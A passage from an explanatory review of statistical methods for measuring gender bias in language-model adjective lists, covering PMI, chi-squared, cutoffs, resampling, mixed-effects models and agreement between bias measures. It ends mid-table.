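Chi-squared and z measure how strong the evidence is for a difference, so they grow with the number of names, as in DisCo. With ten times as many names and the same rates, the chi-squared value for "good" would rise from 10.8 to 108, almost the current value for "beautiful". The differences, ratios and PMI values would stay the same.

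This also happens within a single ranking. An adjective that the model proposed for 6 women and 4 men would be as one-sided as "beautiful", but its chi-squared value would be only 10.1, just below that of "good". In a study with a quarter of a million names, a ranking by test statistic could easily favour common adjectives with small gender differences.

Chi-squared is also unreliable for very rare words. It gives "translucent" a p-value of about 0.0005. But if three of the 1,000 names receive an adjective at random, the probability that all three are women's is about 0.008, which is about 15 times higher. The chi-squared p-value is an approximation, and it is inaccurate when the expected counts are this small (0.6 women and 2.4 men).

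The z-score handles "translucent" better because the small count for men makes the standard error very large. The strength of the prior is a choice, but using 10 or 200 imaginary names per gender instead of 50 changes the scores without changing the order of the four adjectives.

In the Senate speeches, z-scores with a very weak prior brought the central words of the debate to the top but left some function words there too. Monroe and colleagues then based the prior on how often senators used each word across all topics. This removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the top 20 Republican words and brought in words such as "infant" and "brutal".

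They also tried a prior that sets a word's deviation to exactly zero unless there is clear evidence for a nonzero value. This is equivalent to the L1 penalty that Hoyle and colleagues used for books. In speeches congratulating sports teams, where the parties have little to disagree about, it left only a handful of words with nonzero partisan scores. An L1 penalty is therefore useful for deciding which words belong on a list, but the size of the scores depends on the penalty's strength.

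A log ratio with a confidence interval shows both the size of a difference and its reliability. *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) calculates this interval from the word counts. For a word that makes up a small share of each group's text, the standard error of the log ratio is roughly √(1/a + 1/c), where a and c are the word's counts for women and men. "Beautiful", with counts of 60 for women and 40 for men, is six times as common for women relative to the amount of text for each group, and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 9 times. With counts of 6 and 4, the ratio would still be six, but the interval would run from 1.7 to 21.

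Ranking by the lower end of this interval would put "beautiful" well ahead of the rarer "translucent" while still showing how one-sided each word is. The formula still needs smoothing for "translucent", because otherwise it would divide by zero.

### What counting leaves out

All these measures start from counts of names, which discard much of the information in the model's probabilities. Suppose "good" has an average probability of 12% for women's names and 6% for men's, but is in the top 20 for every name. Both rates are then 100%, and every measure gives zero.

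A cutoff can also turn a tiny difference into a large one. Suppose only the top 20 adjectives count. If "brave" ranks 20th for a man with a probability of 0.50%, and 21st for a woman with 0.49%, it counts only for the man. If this happened for every pair of names, "brave" would look like an exclusively male word.

*When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) measured this kind of exaggeration in decision models, which are language models that choose between fixed options. One of them, clef-flash, had to guess whether a girl or a boy had written phrases that gave no clue. It gave "girl" an average probability of 59% relative to "boy". But when its top answer was either "girl" or "boy", it was "girl" 89% of the time.

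Ranks, which the Spanish study uses instead of yes-or-no counts, keep the order of the words but not the distances between their probabilities. Three words with probabilities of 40%, 5% and 4% get the same ranks as three words with 6%, 5% and 4%.

Keeping only words above a certain probability, as Lauscher and colleagues did, doesn't guarantee a more accurate measure of bias. Havinga tested a confidence threshold on questions about two people that didn't contain enough information for an answer. Among the answers that named one of the people, counting only the confident ones raised the share that followed a stereotype from 76% to 85% in one model and lowered it from 72% to 67% in another.

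A researcher could avoid the generation cutoff by choosing a set of adjectives and recording the probability of each one for every name. This takes no extra runs of the model, because softmax already gives every word in the vocabulary a probability. The researcher would still have to decide how to treat very small probabilities. On a logarithmic scale, a change from 0.0001% to 0.0002% counts as much as a change from 10% to 20%.

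### Moving the generation cutoff

The invented counts came from the model's top 20 adjectives for each name. This table adds equally invented rates for its top 5 and top 40:

| Adjective | Top 5: women / men | Top 20: women / men | Top 40: women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 60% / 40% | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% |
| brave | 3% / 12% | 15% / 30% | 25% / 40% |
| beautiful | 15% / 1% | 30% / 5% | 40% / 15% |
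| translucent | 0 / 0 | 1.5% / 0 | 6% / 5% |

"Translucent" appears only for women in the top 20 because it ranks slightly lower on the men's lists. In the top 40, it appears for 12 women and 40 men, and its log ratio falls to 0.18. With a cutoff of 5, it would not appear in the study.

The other ratios shrink as the cutoff rises. "Beautiful" is 15 times as common for women as for men in the top 5, 6 times in the top 20 and 2.7 times in the top 40. If the researcher kept the whole vocabulary, every name would receive every adjective and all the ratios would be 1. Differences in rates change less regularly, because they depend on how many names receive the word as well as on how unevenly it is split between men and women. For "beautiful", the difference rises from 14 percentage points to 25 and then stays there.

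No single cutoff is correct. A low cutoff shows the model's strongest associations but produces many zeros, while a high one includes words to which the model assigns a low probability for both men and women. If two studies use different cutoffs, a larger ratio in one doesn't necessarily mean that its model is more biased.

### Moving the reporting cutoff

The reporting cutoff doesn't change any adjective's score, but it can change the conclusion about the list as a whole. Suppose six of the ten adjectives most strongly linked to women are about the body, compared with one of the top ten for men. Further down both lists, one adjective in ten is about the body:

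| Adjectives per gender | About the body, women | About the body, men |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 (60%) | 1 (10%) |
| 100 | 15 (15%) | 10 (10%) |
| 200 | 25 (12.5%) | 20 (10%) |

The difference looks strong in the top ten but almost disappears in the top 200, because the weakly gendered words outnumber the strong ones. This may be why Stańczak and colleagues found no significant difference for the body class in their top 100, even though "beautiful" and "lovely" led the women's list. A longer list doesn't always hide such a pattern, since Hoyle and colleagues used 200 adjectives per list and still found one in books.

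With a short list, though, a large gap can more easily arise by chance. Randomly redistributing the 20 adjectives in the two top tens would produce a gap of at least six against one about 6% of the time.

A researcher could also keep every adjective that scores above a threshold instead of a fixed number of adjectives. The list would then be short if few adjectives were strongly gendered. But a threshold based on statistical significance would need a correction for the number of words tested, as in DisCo.

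### Checking whether a ranking is stable

The easiest check is to repeat the analysis with several cutoffs and measures. In the invented data, "beautiful" ranks first or second under every measure and leans towards women at every generation cutoff, while "translucent" does neither.

Resampling shows how much a ranking depends on which names are used. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws 200 women's names and 800 men's names at random from the original list, putting each name back before the next draw, and recalculates the ranking. After 1,000 repetitions, each adjective has a range of scores and the percentage of repetitions in which it made the ranking.

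The researcher should resample whole names, not individual adjectives, because the 20 adjectives for one name are related. Havinga applied the same principle to a test with 3,150 pairs of otherwise identical texts about a man and a woman. The pairs were variations on only 70 decisions, so Havinga resampled the decisions. Resampling the 3,150 pairs as if they were unrelated would have made the results look more certain than they were.

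Resampling can't correct for what the original sample missed. No man in the invented data received "translucent", so no man in a resample can receive it. In about 5% of the resamples the word would disappear, and in the rest it would appear only for women.

Changing the balance of the test data can also change a score. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) tested one occupation classifier on differently balanced texts and measured whether its predictions were equally reliable for men and women. A score of zero would mean no bias. The classifier scored 1.94 on the original texts, 0.74 after the genders in each occupation were balanced by repeating texts, and 9.15 after they were balanced by removing texts. Orgad and Belinkov recommend balanced test data, but their results show that the method of balancing also affects the score.

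Shuffling the gender labels, as Google did with DisCo, shows what a ranking looks like when gender has no effect. The researcher randomly labels 200 of the 1,000 names "women" and the rest "men", recalculates every score, and repeats this many times. Suppose the model generated each of 500 rare adjectives for exactly three names. After a shuffle, about four would appear only for "women" and about 256 only for "men". Those four would tie with "translucent" at the top of the women's list by log ratio, so the score for "translucent" is not evidence of bias.

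Shuffling would also help explain the low deviation scores for men in the politicians study, because it keeps the ratio of four men to one woman. If the top scores for "men" were still far lower than those for "women" after a shuffle, the imbalance in numbers would be producing at least part of the gap. The study's permutation test can't show this because it compares the meanings of the words on the finished lists, not their deviation scores.

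*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly shuffled all the words in five copies of Wikipedia, so that no word had any real link with gender. Scores that compared word vectors still showed a male bias that grew with a word's frequency, while PMI showed no clear dependence on frequency. This favours PMI, but the result is an average over many words, and a single rare word can still have a high PMI by chance.

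Shuffling also requires enough words. Valentini and colleagues tested occupations using only eight words for each gender, such as "he" and "she". Shuffling those 16 words showed a significant gender difference for only two occupations, while a test on the underlying counts showed one for most of them. Studies with hundreds of names don't have this problem, but those with a dozen pairs of nouns might.

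Overlap between lists combines these checks into one number. A researcher can divide the names into two random halves, rank the adjectives for each half, and count how many words the two top 100s share. Two random lists of 100 adjectives would share about 10 words if drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 and about 77 if drawn from a vocabulary of 130, so the count should be compared with the overlap expected by chance.

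### A statistical model instead of a ranking

Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, estimate one gender difference for a whole group of adjectives instead of ranking them. Their statistical model allows for differences between templates and between words.

Their test runs from trait to gender. The studies of politicians, first names and Spanish nouns give the model a person and let it propose a description. Shrestha and colleagues give it the description and hide the person. For "my father is a cautious person", they hide "father" and record the probability that the model gives that word. They then hide "cautious" as well and record the probability again. The association score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second:

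score = ln(p(gender word, trait visible) / p(gender word, trait hidden))

Suppose the model gives "father" a probability of 2% when "cautious" is visible and 1% when it is hidden, and gives "mother" 1.5% in both cases. "Father" then scores 0.69 and "mother" scores zero, so "cautious" is more strongly associated with men. Dividing by the probability when "cautious" is hidden prevents "father" from scoring higher just because the model gives it a higher probability in general.

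This score has the same form as PMI. If a model's predictions all came from one consistent probability distribution, testing from trait to gender would give the same result as testing from gender to trait. A masked model's predictions aren't guaranteed to be consistent in this way, so the two directions can give different results. Testing from trait to gender also requires choosing the adjectives in advance. The researchers took 47 words for four character traits and 35 for five personality traits from psychology, and combined them with 94 pairs of gendered nouns and pronouns in six templates.

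### Random effects, weights and effect sizes

The statistical model is a linear mixed-effects model. In simplified form, it divides each association score into five parts:

score = overall average + gender + template + trait word + remaining variation

Gender is a fixed effect because the researchers want to estimate its influence on the scores. Template and trait word are random effects, so the model gives each template and each word its own adjustment. It treats the six templates as a sample from all those the researchers could have used. If one template produces high scores for everyone, that template's adjustment accounts for this, and it isn't left as unexplained variation.

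The researchers also give more weight to sentences that are more natural according to the language model. They measure this by pseudo-perplexity, hiding one word at a time and combining how badly the model predicts each one. For the larger BERT, "She is a considerate person" has a pseudo-perplexity of 1.8, while "She is a concerned person" has 13.8. The weight is 1 divided by the pseudo-perplexity, so the first sentence counts almost eight times as much as the second. Giving odd sentences less weight makes sense, but the weighting risks being circular. If a model scores "considerate" as more natural for women than for men, its sentences about considerate women will also get more weight.

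Shrestha and colleagues measure the size of a difference with R², the share of the variation in the scores that gender explains. They call an R² of 0.01 to 0.09 small and 0.09 to 0.25 medium, and treat anything below 0.01 as no bias, even if the difference is statistically significant. This cutoff is useful because, with thousands of test sentences, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant.

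The method was first tried on data from *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (Bartl, Nissim and Gatt, 2020), which tested BERT on 60 professions. For professions with about equal numbers of men and women, the new estimate was 0.41 in men's favour, almost identical to the original 0.40. For professions dominated by women, it was 0.83 in women's favour instead of 1.18. The direction of the results didn't change. The method also provided an estimate of how much of the variation gender explained, which was 13% in the balanced group and 50% in professions dominated by men.

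### Results for seven models

The table counts how many of the nine traits had at least a small effect in each model:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Traits with an effect | Largest R² | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT Base | 12 | 0 | 0.002 | none |
| ALBERT Large | 18 | 0 | 0.004 | none |
| DistilBERT | 66 | 6 | 0.037 | women |
| BERT Base | 110 | 1 | 0.010 | women |
| RoBERTa Base | 125 | 3 | 0.02 | women (2), men (1) |
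| BERT Large | 340 | 8 | 0.041 | men |
| RoBERTa Large | 355 | 8 | 0.127 | women |

All the traits in the main test are positive, so a result of "women" means the model links favourable words more strongly with women. RoBERTa Large showed the largest effect, a difference of 1.08 towards women for serenity. Words such as "patient" and "forgiving" raised the probability of women's terms about three times as much as they did for men's terms. Even for this effect, gender explained only 13% of the variation.

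The two largest models had the most effects but in opposite directions, so the results don't support the claim that bigger models favour one gender. Shrestha and colleagues say their data can't show whether size causes the bias. The models also differ in whether they match people's self-ratings. Women tend to rate themselves higher on agreeableness than men do, and RoBERTa Large also links it with women, but BERT Large links it with men.

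The apparent preference for women in RoBERTa Large shrank when the researchers added negative traits, such as "selfish" and "lazy". They reversed the scores for these words, so that a link between women and "selfish" counted against women. The difference fell from 0.76 to 0.07 for extroversion and from 0.70 to 0.01 for agreeableness. The model must therefore have linked the negative words more strongly to women too. Much of the apparent preference was a link between women and personality words in general.

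### When the gender difference depends on the template

The choice of templates affected the results even more. Two of the six are plain sentences, such as "my mother is cautious". The other four contain the word "personality", as in "she is known for her cautious personality". These are the differences for BERT Large, where positive numbers favour men:

| Trait | Plain templates | Templates with "personality" | All six |
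|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.49 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Emotional stability | 2.50 | 0.28 | 1.01 |
| Serenity | 1.95 | −0.32 | 0.47 |

The figure for all six templates describes neither kind well. The random effect for templates that Shrestha and colleagues use allows some templates to score higher than others. But it assumes the same gap between men and women in all of them, which is clearly not true here.

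A random slope would let the gender difference vary between templates, and would usually widen the margin of error. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of bias in how chat models refuse requests, uses random slopes to let each of 24 models respond differently to the same change. The hiring study *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) uses only the simpler kind of random effect, with separate adjustments for each résumé, model and pair of names.

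The statistical model also has to match how the data was collected. Shrestha and colleagues applied theirs to CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one follows a stereotype more closely than the other, and found no significant bias in RoBERTa. Yet RoBERTa gave the more stereotypical sentence a higher score in 77 of the 105 pairs about religion, a result that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 times. Their analysis grouped the sentences by length but not by pair, so large differences between unrelated sentences probably hid the small, consistent differences within pairs.

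A mixed-effects model with a random slope for each adjective could also produce a ranking. It would estimate a separate gender difference for every word and pull the estimates for rare or erratic words towards the average. The resulting deviation scores would be much like those Monroe and colleagues obtained with a prior, but would also account for templates.

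## What the word lists can and cannot show

A ranking that is stable across different names, templates and cutoffs can still be hard to interpret. "Pregnant" and "fragile" both score high for women because the models generate them far more often for women than for men. Biology explains the association with "pregnant", but the one with "fragile" looks like a stereotype. Stańczak and colleagues give these two words as examples of harmless and potentially harmful bias. The scores don't distinguish between the two kinds, so the reader has to sort the words by hand.

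### Sorting the English lists

The published English lists have ten words for each gender under each sentiment, or 60 entries in total. This is one way to sort them:

| Group | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about gender | pregnant (twice), female (twice) | none |
| Likely stereotypes | beautiful, lovely, beloved, sweet, fragile, naughty, maternal, blonde | bold, mighty, great |
| Possibly real lives or press coverage | divorced (twice), educated | renowned, notable, independent, American, Filipino, fascist |
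| Not a description of a person | bella (twice), women (twice), couple (twice), agriculture, marry, next, another | like, support, out, first, undergraduate, based, archeological, hilly, embroider, retail, socially, bottled |
| No clear reading | translucent, misty, dear, mere, lower | vital, modest, monumental, stolen, forbidden, tragic, insulting, variable, distinguishing |

A reader could learn much about how the models treat male and female politicians only from the second and third groups, which contain 20 of the 60 entries. These 20 include five words from each positive top ten, three from each negative top ten, and four from the neutral top tens (three for women and one for men).

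Another reader would sort some of these words differently. "Independent" might praise a man's character or mean that he belongs to no political party. "Dear" might be the start of a letter, and "Misty", like "Bella", is also a first name. Part of the score for "blonde" may come from spelling, since many English writers use "blonde" for women and "blond" for men.

Writers use "pregnant" almost only for women, but most female politicians are not pregnant at any given time. PMI measures how strongly a word is associated with one gender, not how often a model generates it. If one model generated "pregnant" for one woman in 1,000 and another for nine women in ten, and neither ever did so for a man, the word would have the same PMI with women in both. The second model would still greatly overstate how many female politicians are pregnant. Publishing the share of women who received each word would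 show the difference.

At least three things could explain why the models generate "divorced" more often for women than for men. More of the female politicians than the male ones may be divorced, journalists may mention women's divorces more often, or the models may connect women in general with marriage. A researcher could test the third explanation by checking which politicians had divorced. If the models generated the word just as often for women who had never married, it wouldn't reflect those women's lives.

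A model may also put a word next to a name because the two are associated, not because the word describes the person. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested nine language models on short texts about a person of unstated gender. When a concept linked with women was merely in the background, the models guessed that the person was female in 34.8% of their answers, compared with 14.2% for a control text. In the models' next-word probabilities, a background concept had 81% of the effect of one that the text attributed to the person. The study tested how concepts affect guesses about gender. If gender affects word choice in the same way, a model could put "divorced" beside a woman's name simply because texts about women often mention marriage.

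### Gender knowledge and gender bias

A model needs some gender associations to understand ordinary sentences. *DIFAIR* (Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar, 2023) introduces a test for masked language models that scores this knowledge separately from bias. The test has 2,506 English sentences, most from Wikipedia and the rest from Reddit, each with one gendered word blanked out. The context determines the missing word's gender in 984 sentences but not in the other 1,522. The researchers replaced names and dates with random ones so that a model couldn't rely on having seen a sentence before.

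For each sentence, they take the model's most probable male word and its most probable female word and calculate the gap between the two probabilities. This gives three scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

- **Knowledge:** the average gap in the sentences where the context settles the gender.
- **Neutrality:** 100 minus the average gap in the other sentences.
- **Combined score:** the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low.

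Suppose a model fills "[blank] missed the train" with "he" at 50% and "she" at 30%. The gap is 20 points, so neutrality is 80. For "The actress forgot [blank] lines", it gives "her" 75% and "his" 15%, so knowledge is 60. The combined score is 2 × 80 × 60 / 140, or about 69. On the real test, a person scored 94 and the best model, XLNet-large, scored 70.

Zakizadeh and colleagues then tested models after several treatments for bias, including the two that Google had tried in 2020:

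| Model | Training | Knowledge | Neutrality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | Original | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| BERT Base | Gender-swapped text | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| BERT Base | More dropout | 55.2 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| BERT Large | Original | 64.8 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| BERT Large | Gender-swapped text | 44.3 | 84.3 | 58.1 |
| BERT Large | More dropout | 19.7 | 91.1 | 32.4 |
| RoBERTa Base | Original | 58.0 | 73.4 | 64.8 |
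| RoBERTa Base | More dropout | 57.3 | 78.9 | 66.4 |

Extra dropout had looked like the best way to reduce bias in BERT Large, judging by Google's count of gender-linked words. Here it makes BERT Large much more neutral but cuts its knowledge score by more than two thirds. In RoBERTa, the same method barely lowers the knowledge score. Reducing bias therefore often damages useful knowledge, but not always.

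A model can get a person's gender wrong without lowering its knowledge score, because the published formula uses the absolute gap between the two probabilities. A model that gave "his" 75% and "her" 15% in the sentence about the actress would also score 60. A model can also look neutral because it gives every gendered word a low probability. DistilBERT, a smaller copy of BERT, scored 93.6 for neutrality, but a gendered word was its first choice in only 58% of the sentences that called for one, compared with 80% for BERT Base.

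It also isn't always clear whether a model's preference for one gender reflects bias or knowledge. Most of the models favoured one gender more strongly when the researchers put earlier dates into the neutral sentences. Someone guessing the gender of a member of parliament in 1925 would also say "male", and would usually be right.

A list of adjectives mixes knowledge and bias because the name already indicates the person's gender to the model. Shrinking every difference on the list would weaken the link between women and both "pregnant" and "fragile".

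Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, describe the same problem in tests of chat models. They distinguish descriptive tests, which have a factual answer, from normative tests, which apply a stated value, such as treating equally qualified applicants alike. A third kind, correlation tests, compares a model's continuations of "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as" without specifying whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it should be. Comparing adjective lists is a correlation test. Wang and colleagues consider such tests useful for finding things to investigate, but too vague to show whether a model treats groups differently for a good reason.

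They also found that telling a chat model to be unbiased could make it deny true differences. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither gender was. The models they tested date from 2024. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) disputes that such errors come from a lack of knowledge. It proposes that models use equal treatment as a shortcut when they have to recognize a difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. Splitting the task into those two steps improved the answers of ten models on four benchmarks.

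### Warm words and narrow subjects

In most of the English models, the top adjectives for women were more positive than those for men. This doesn't show that the models favour women, because the positive words for each gender describe different qualities. Of the ten positive words at the top of the women's list, only "educated" describes something a voter might look for in a politician. Most of the others are about looks, affection or family. The men's list includes "bold", "renowned" and "independent".

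Suppose a model describes one politician as lovely, charming, sweet and caring, and another as brilliant, experienced, stubborn and ruthless. The first description is 100% positive and the second 50%, but only the second gives much idea of how the person would do the job. Psychologists use the term "benevolent sexism" for attitudes that sound favourable but keep women in a limited role. A sentiment lexicon can't detect this because it rates each word separately, so "beautiful" counts as positive whether it describes an actress or a government minister.

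An even balance of positive and negative words is poor evidence that a model is unbiased, so researchers need to score subject matter separately. Hoyle and colleagues had already found that the adjectives used for men and women in books differed more in subject than in tone.

### What people write about politicians

Researchers can check the models' lists against comments by real people. *Quantifying Gender Biases Towards Politicians on Reddit* is based on 10 million English comments from July 2018 to December 2019. Two of its three researchers, Karolina Stańczak and Isabelle Augenstein, also worked on the study of politicians' names in language models.

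The researchers used a parser to find the nouns, adjectives and adverbs attached to each politician, then ranked them by PMI. At first, the top ten words for women included "Somalian" and "Cherokee", because of comments about Ilhan Omar, who was born in Somalia, and about Elizabeth Warren's claims of Cherokee ancestry. Both words dropped out of the top ten when the researchers counted how many politicians each word was used for instead of how many times it occurred. The new list for women began with "chairwoman", "pantsuit", "matriarch" and "facelift", and the list for men with "bloke", "wanker", "prince" and "lawful".

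Two annotators sorted the top 100 words for each gender by subject. On a sample of 50 words, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. These are the main results:

| Subject | Women's top 100 | Men's top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 19 | 3 |
| Clothing | 7 | 0 |
| Family and relationships | 6 | 0 |
| Profession or political belief | 7 | 20 |
| Other personal qualities, such as "intelligent" or "rude" | 18 | 13 |

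The differences for the body and for profession and belief were statistically significant, but the difference for personal qualities was not. The two lists were similar in tone. Both had few positive words, and neither had significantly more negative words than the other. The difference in pleasantness across whole comments was also negligible.

The models' English lists match these results in several ways. Both link women with words about looks and family ("blonde" and "divorced" from the models, "brunette" and "matriarch" from Reddit), and both link men with political beliefs. The models' lists for men include "fascist", "bolshevik" and "capitalist".

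The models' adjectives differ in tone from Reddit's. Reddit's words about women's bodies were mostly negative or neutral, while the models' best-known ones, "beautiful" and "lovely", are compliments. The models' words for men were also more negative than those for women, which wasn't true on Reddit. The training text may partly explain this, since most of the English models had trained on Wikipedia and books, where insults like "wanker" are rare. The gender difference in words about bodies is also much clearer on Reddit, because Stańczak and colleagues found no significant difference for that class of adjective in the models.

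The published model lists have no words about clothing, but that may only be because the study of models kept just adjectives and verbs, which excluded nouns like "pantsuit" and "scarf."

The Reddit data has weaknesses too. In a check of 100 comments, the program that matched names to politicians identified the right woman only half the time, and the researchers estimate that they captured about 31% of the discussion of women. Nearly 89% of the comments are about politicians born in the United States, whereas the names used to test the models come from all over the world. The results stayed similar when the researchers removed every comment about Donald Trump.

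### A mirror or an amplifier

If people and models make similar distinctions, the models may just be repeating what people wrote. Testing this would require counting the adjectives around the same names in the models' training text. Stańczak and colleagues write that language models reflect the biases in text and may amplify them, but they didn't make that count, and their lists alone can't show whether the models repeat the biases or amplify them.

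Even with the count, whether the model amplifies the bias in its training text would depend on how bias is measured. Suppose the training text describes 3% of female politicians and 1% of male ones as beautiful, and the model generates the word for 30% of the women and 10% of the men. The ratio is still three to one, but the difference has grown from 2 percentage points to 20, so the model amplifies the bias only if bias is measured by the difference. The generation cutoff could also exaggerate a small difference in probability.

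Research on other tasks gives reason to doubt that models simply reproduce the patterns in their training data. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined models that translate speech and have to choose a grammatical gender for words about people. The training data contained more masculine forms overall, but a word's most common gender in that data was a poor guide to the gender any of the models would choose for it.

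*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) compared generative models with a survey of people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about 22 roles at work and at home. When asked directly which gender they associated with a role, the models roughly agreed with people in each country. When they wrote stories or scripts with a main character in the same role, they made the character male more often than their direct answers would suggest. The male share came close to the 75% that earlier studies had found in film and television.

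The models exaggerated the role of men compared with the survey, but reproduced it fairly accurately compared with film and television. The choice of comparison would also matter for politicians. On Reddit, body words made up far more of the women's list in the pro-Trump forum r/the_Donald than in left-leaning forums, so a model could exaggerate the emphasis on women's bodies compared with the left-leaning forums but understate it compared with r/the_Donald.

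### Naming the harm

Comparing the word lists with the training text can show whether a model exaggerates a difference, but not whether the difference does harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) argues that anyone who calls a system's behaviour "bias" should explain what is harmful about it, in what way, to whom and why. Its survey of 146 papers on bias in language technology found that many left this out. About a third gave no ethical reason for their work, often citing only the system's performance. Some 16% named both a direct harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant one, such as unfair screening of job applicants, and many of these used the distant harm to justify their work without measuring it. A fifth of the papers gave unfair distribution of jobs or resources as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

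For the politicians' lists, an adequate statement of harm might be that a search engine which suggests "beautiful" before a female minister's name harms women in politics by leading voters to judge them by their looks. The lists support only the first step of this argument, that the model associates the word with female politicians. They don't show whether a search engine would display the word or whether it would affect voters' judgments. Blodgett and colleagues don't require proof of such later effects in every case, because they regard a demeaning portrayal as a harm in itself, but they would want researchers to explain why a given word is demeaning, and to whom.

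One reply is that a list can be useful as a description. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (*Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, 2022) point out that data scientists try to remove social biases from word vectors, while social scientists use the same biases as evidence about a culture. One study they review found a correlation of 0.50 between how strongly vectors trained on Google News linked occupations with women and the share of women in those jobs. Blodgett and colleagues excluded studies that use language technology to measure bias in society from their survey, so their criticism isn't aimed at this kind of work. However, this defence only holds if the model reflects its training text reasonably accurately, because a distorted model's adjectives are weak evidence about the people who wrote the text.

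van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, offer another defence that doesn't depend on this. They agree that harm can only be judged where a system meets its users, and that some differences are desirable, as when a program that detects heart disease takes a patient's sex into account. But developers build many different products on one language model and can't test every use in advance. Measuring associations inside the model helps them find the cause of a harmful output and predict where else it might appear. Nor do researchers need to agree on a definition of bias first, van der Wal and colleagues argue, since psychologists have made progress on intelligence without an agreed definition. They do ask researchers to be explicit about their own assumptions.

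This is a good defence of publishing the lists, but not of every conclusion people draw from them. The University of Copenhagen called computers "sexist" in its headline about the politicians study. That is a judgement about harm, and it needs the kind of argument Blodgett and colleagues ask for, as does any decision to change a model. A developer might well want to weaken the link between women and "fragile" but keep the one with "pregnant". For "divorced", the right choice could depend on whether the model is used to rank news stories about a minister or to help write her biography.

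## Agreement with other bias measures and with model behaviour

If a list of gendered adjectives reflects something general about a model, a model with a strongly gendered list should score high on other bias tests. It should also treat men and women differently when it classifies texts or works out whom a pronoun refers to. Researchers have mostly looked for these links using occupations rather than adjectives, so most of their results apply to adjective lists only by analogy.

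*Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes* (Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It uses stereotypes about women to compare the words BERT puts in a blank with the associations in its vectors. The correlation was 0.39 (p = 0.054), which is too weak to establish a link. A p-value that high at this correlation implies only about 25 comparisons, so a larger test might well have found one. In a chat version of LLaMA 2, the correlation was 0.55 and clearly significant. The words BERT generates may therefore partly reflect the associations in its vectors, but they are a poor substitute for examining the vectors directly.

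### Eight measures on five models

Delobelle and colleagues ran eight gender bias measures on five masked models: two sizes of BERT, multilingual BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. If the measures capture the same bias, they should rank the models in a similar order. The table gives each measure's correlations with the measures above it:

| Measure | What it uses | Correlation with the measures above |
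|---|---|---|
| SEAT | vectors of whole sentences | |
| SEAT, early-layer version | word vectors from the first four layers | 0.76 |
| SEAT, single-word version | the vector of the tested word | 0.81 and 0.89 |
| Log probability bias score | probabilities of words such as "he" | −0.49 to −0.14 |
| CrowS-Pairs | probabilities of paired sentences | 0.03 to 0.94 |
| BiasInBios | errors in guessing occupations from biographies | −0.80 to 0.47 |
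| WinoBias | errors in resolving pronouns | −0.05 to 0.72 |
| Skew | gap between male and female pronouns in WinoBias | −0.47 to 0.83 |

The first three measures agree fairly well, but they are versions of the same test. The log probability bias score most resembles an adjective list, because it uses the model's predictions for a blank. It correlates negatively with all three.

With only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Only two of the 28 correlations do, and chance alone would produce one or two. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to treat the measures as interchangeable, but five models are too few to show that they are unrelated. With the 11 English models from the politicians study, a correlation of about 0.60 would be significant.

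The negative correlations with BiasInBios are also puzzling. Delobelle and colleagues expected them because BiasInBios scores rise with bias, but SEAT scores normally do too. The result would therefore mean that models with more stereotyped vectors predicted occupations more fairly.

Delobelle and colleagues recommended using the single-word version of SEAT together with either the log probability score or Google's DisCo, which was not among the eight measures. They also recommended testing the model on the task it will perform.

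### Templates that should have agreed

The same researchers tested whether the choice of template matters. They drew 20 random sets of occupations and scored BERT's bias on each set with 11 templates. Most of the templates were sentences such as "This is the [word]", which are supposed to add no meaning of their own. Two templates that measure the same thing should give higher bias scores to the same sets.

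Different templates often gave results that disagreed. With the vector for the whole sentence, correlations between templates ranged from −0.57 to 0.78. With the vector for the tested word alone, they ranged from −0.18 to 0.97, and the plain templates agreed much better. Even "There is the [word]" and "The [word] is there" did not correlate strongly.

Delobelle and colleagues also measured how much each template changes BERT's predictions for the slot, compared with "This is the [word]". Changing "This" to "That" produced a distance of 0.05. "The [word] is a nurse with superior technical skills" produced 0.72, which is unsurprising because it mentions a nurse. "The [word] is a [blank]" produced 0.83, although the researchers had classed it as a template without meaning. A short template with a blank is therefore not necessarily neutral, and this one is the most like the templates used to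 generate adjectives.

Orgad and Belinkov take their evidence on seed words, the words chosen to represent a gender or a topic, from earlier research. They cite a study by Antoniak and Mimno in which different word lists led to different conclusions about bias. In the method that compares adjective lists, the names are the seed words.

### Opposite results from the same sentences

In *What is Your Favorite Gender, MLM?* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the direction of the bias changes with the measure. The researchers took sentences with one gendered word from TED talks in five languages and made a male and a female version of each. They built one set of pairs by swapping the gendered word using a lexicon, and another mainly from the model's predictions for that word.

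For both sets, they calculated how often the model found the male sentence more likely as a whole. For the second set, they also compared just the probabilities of the male and the female word in the blank. On all three scores, 50 is neutral and a higher number means a preference for men:

| Language | Whole sentence, lexicon pairs | Whole sentence, model's pairs | Single word, model's pairs | Male sentences in the talks |
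|---|---|---|---|---|
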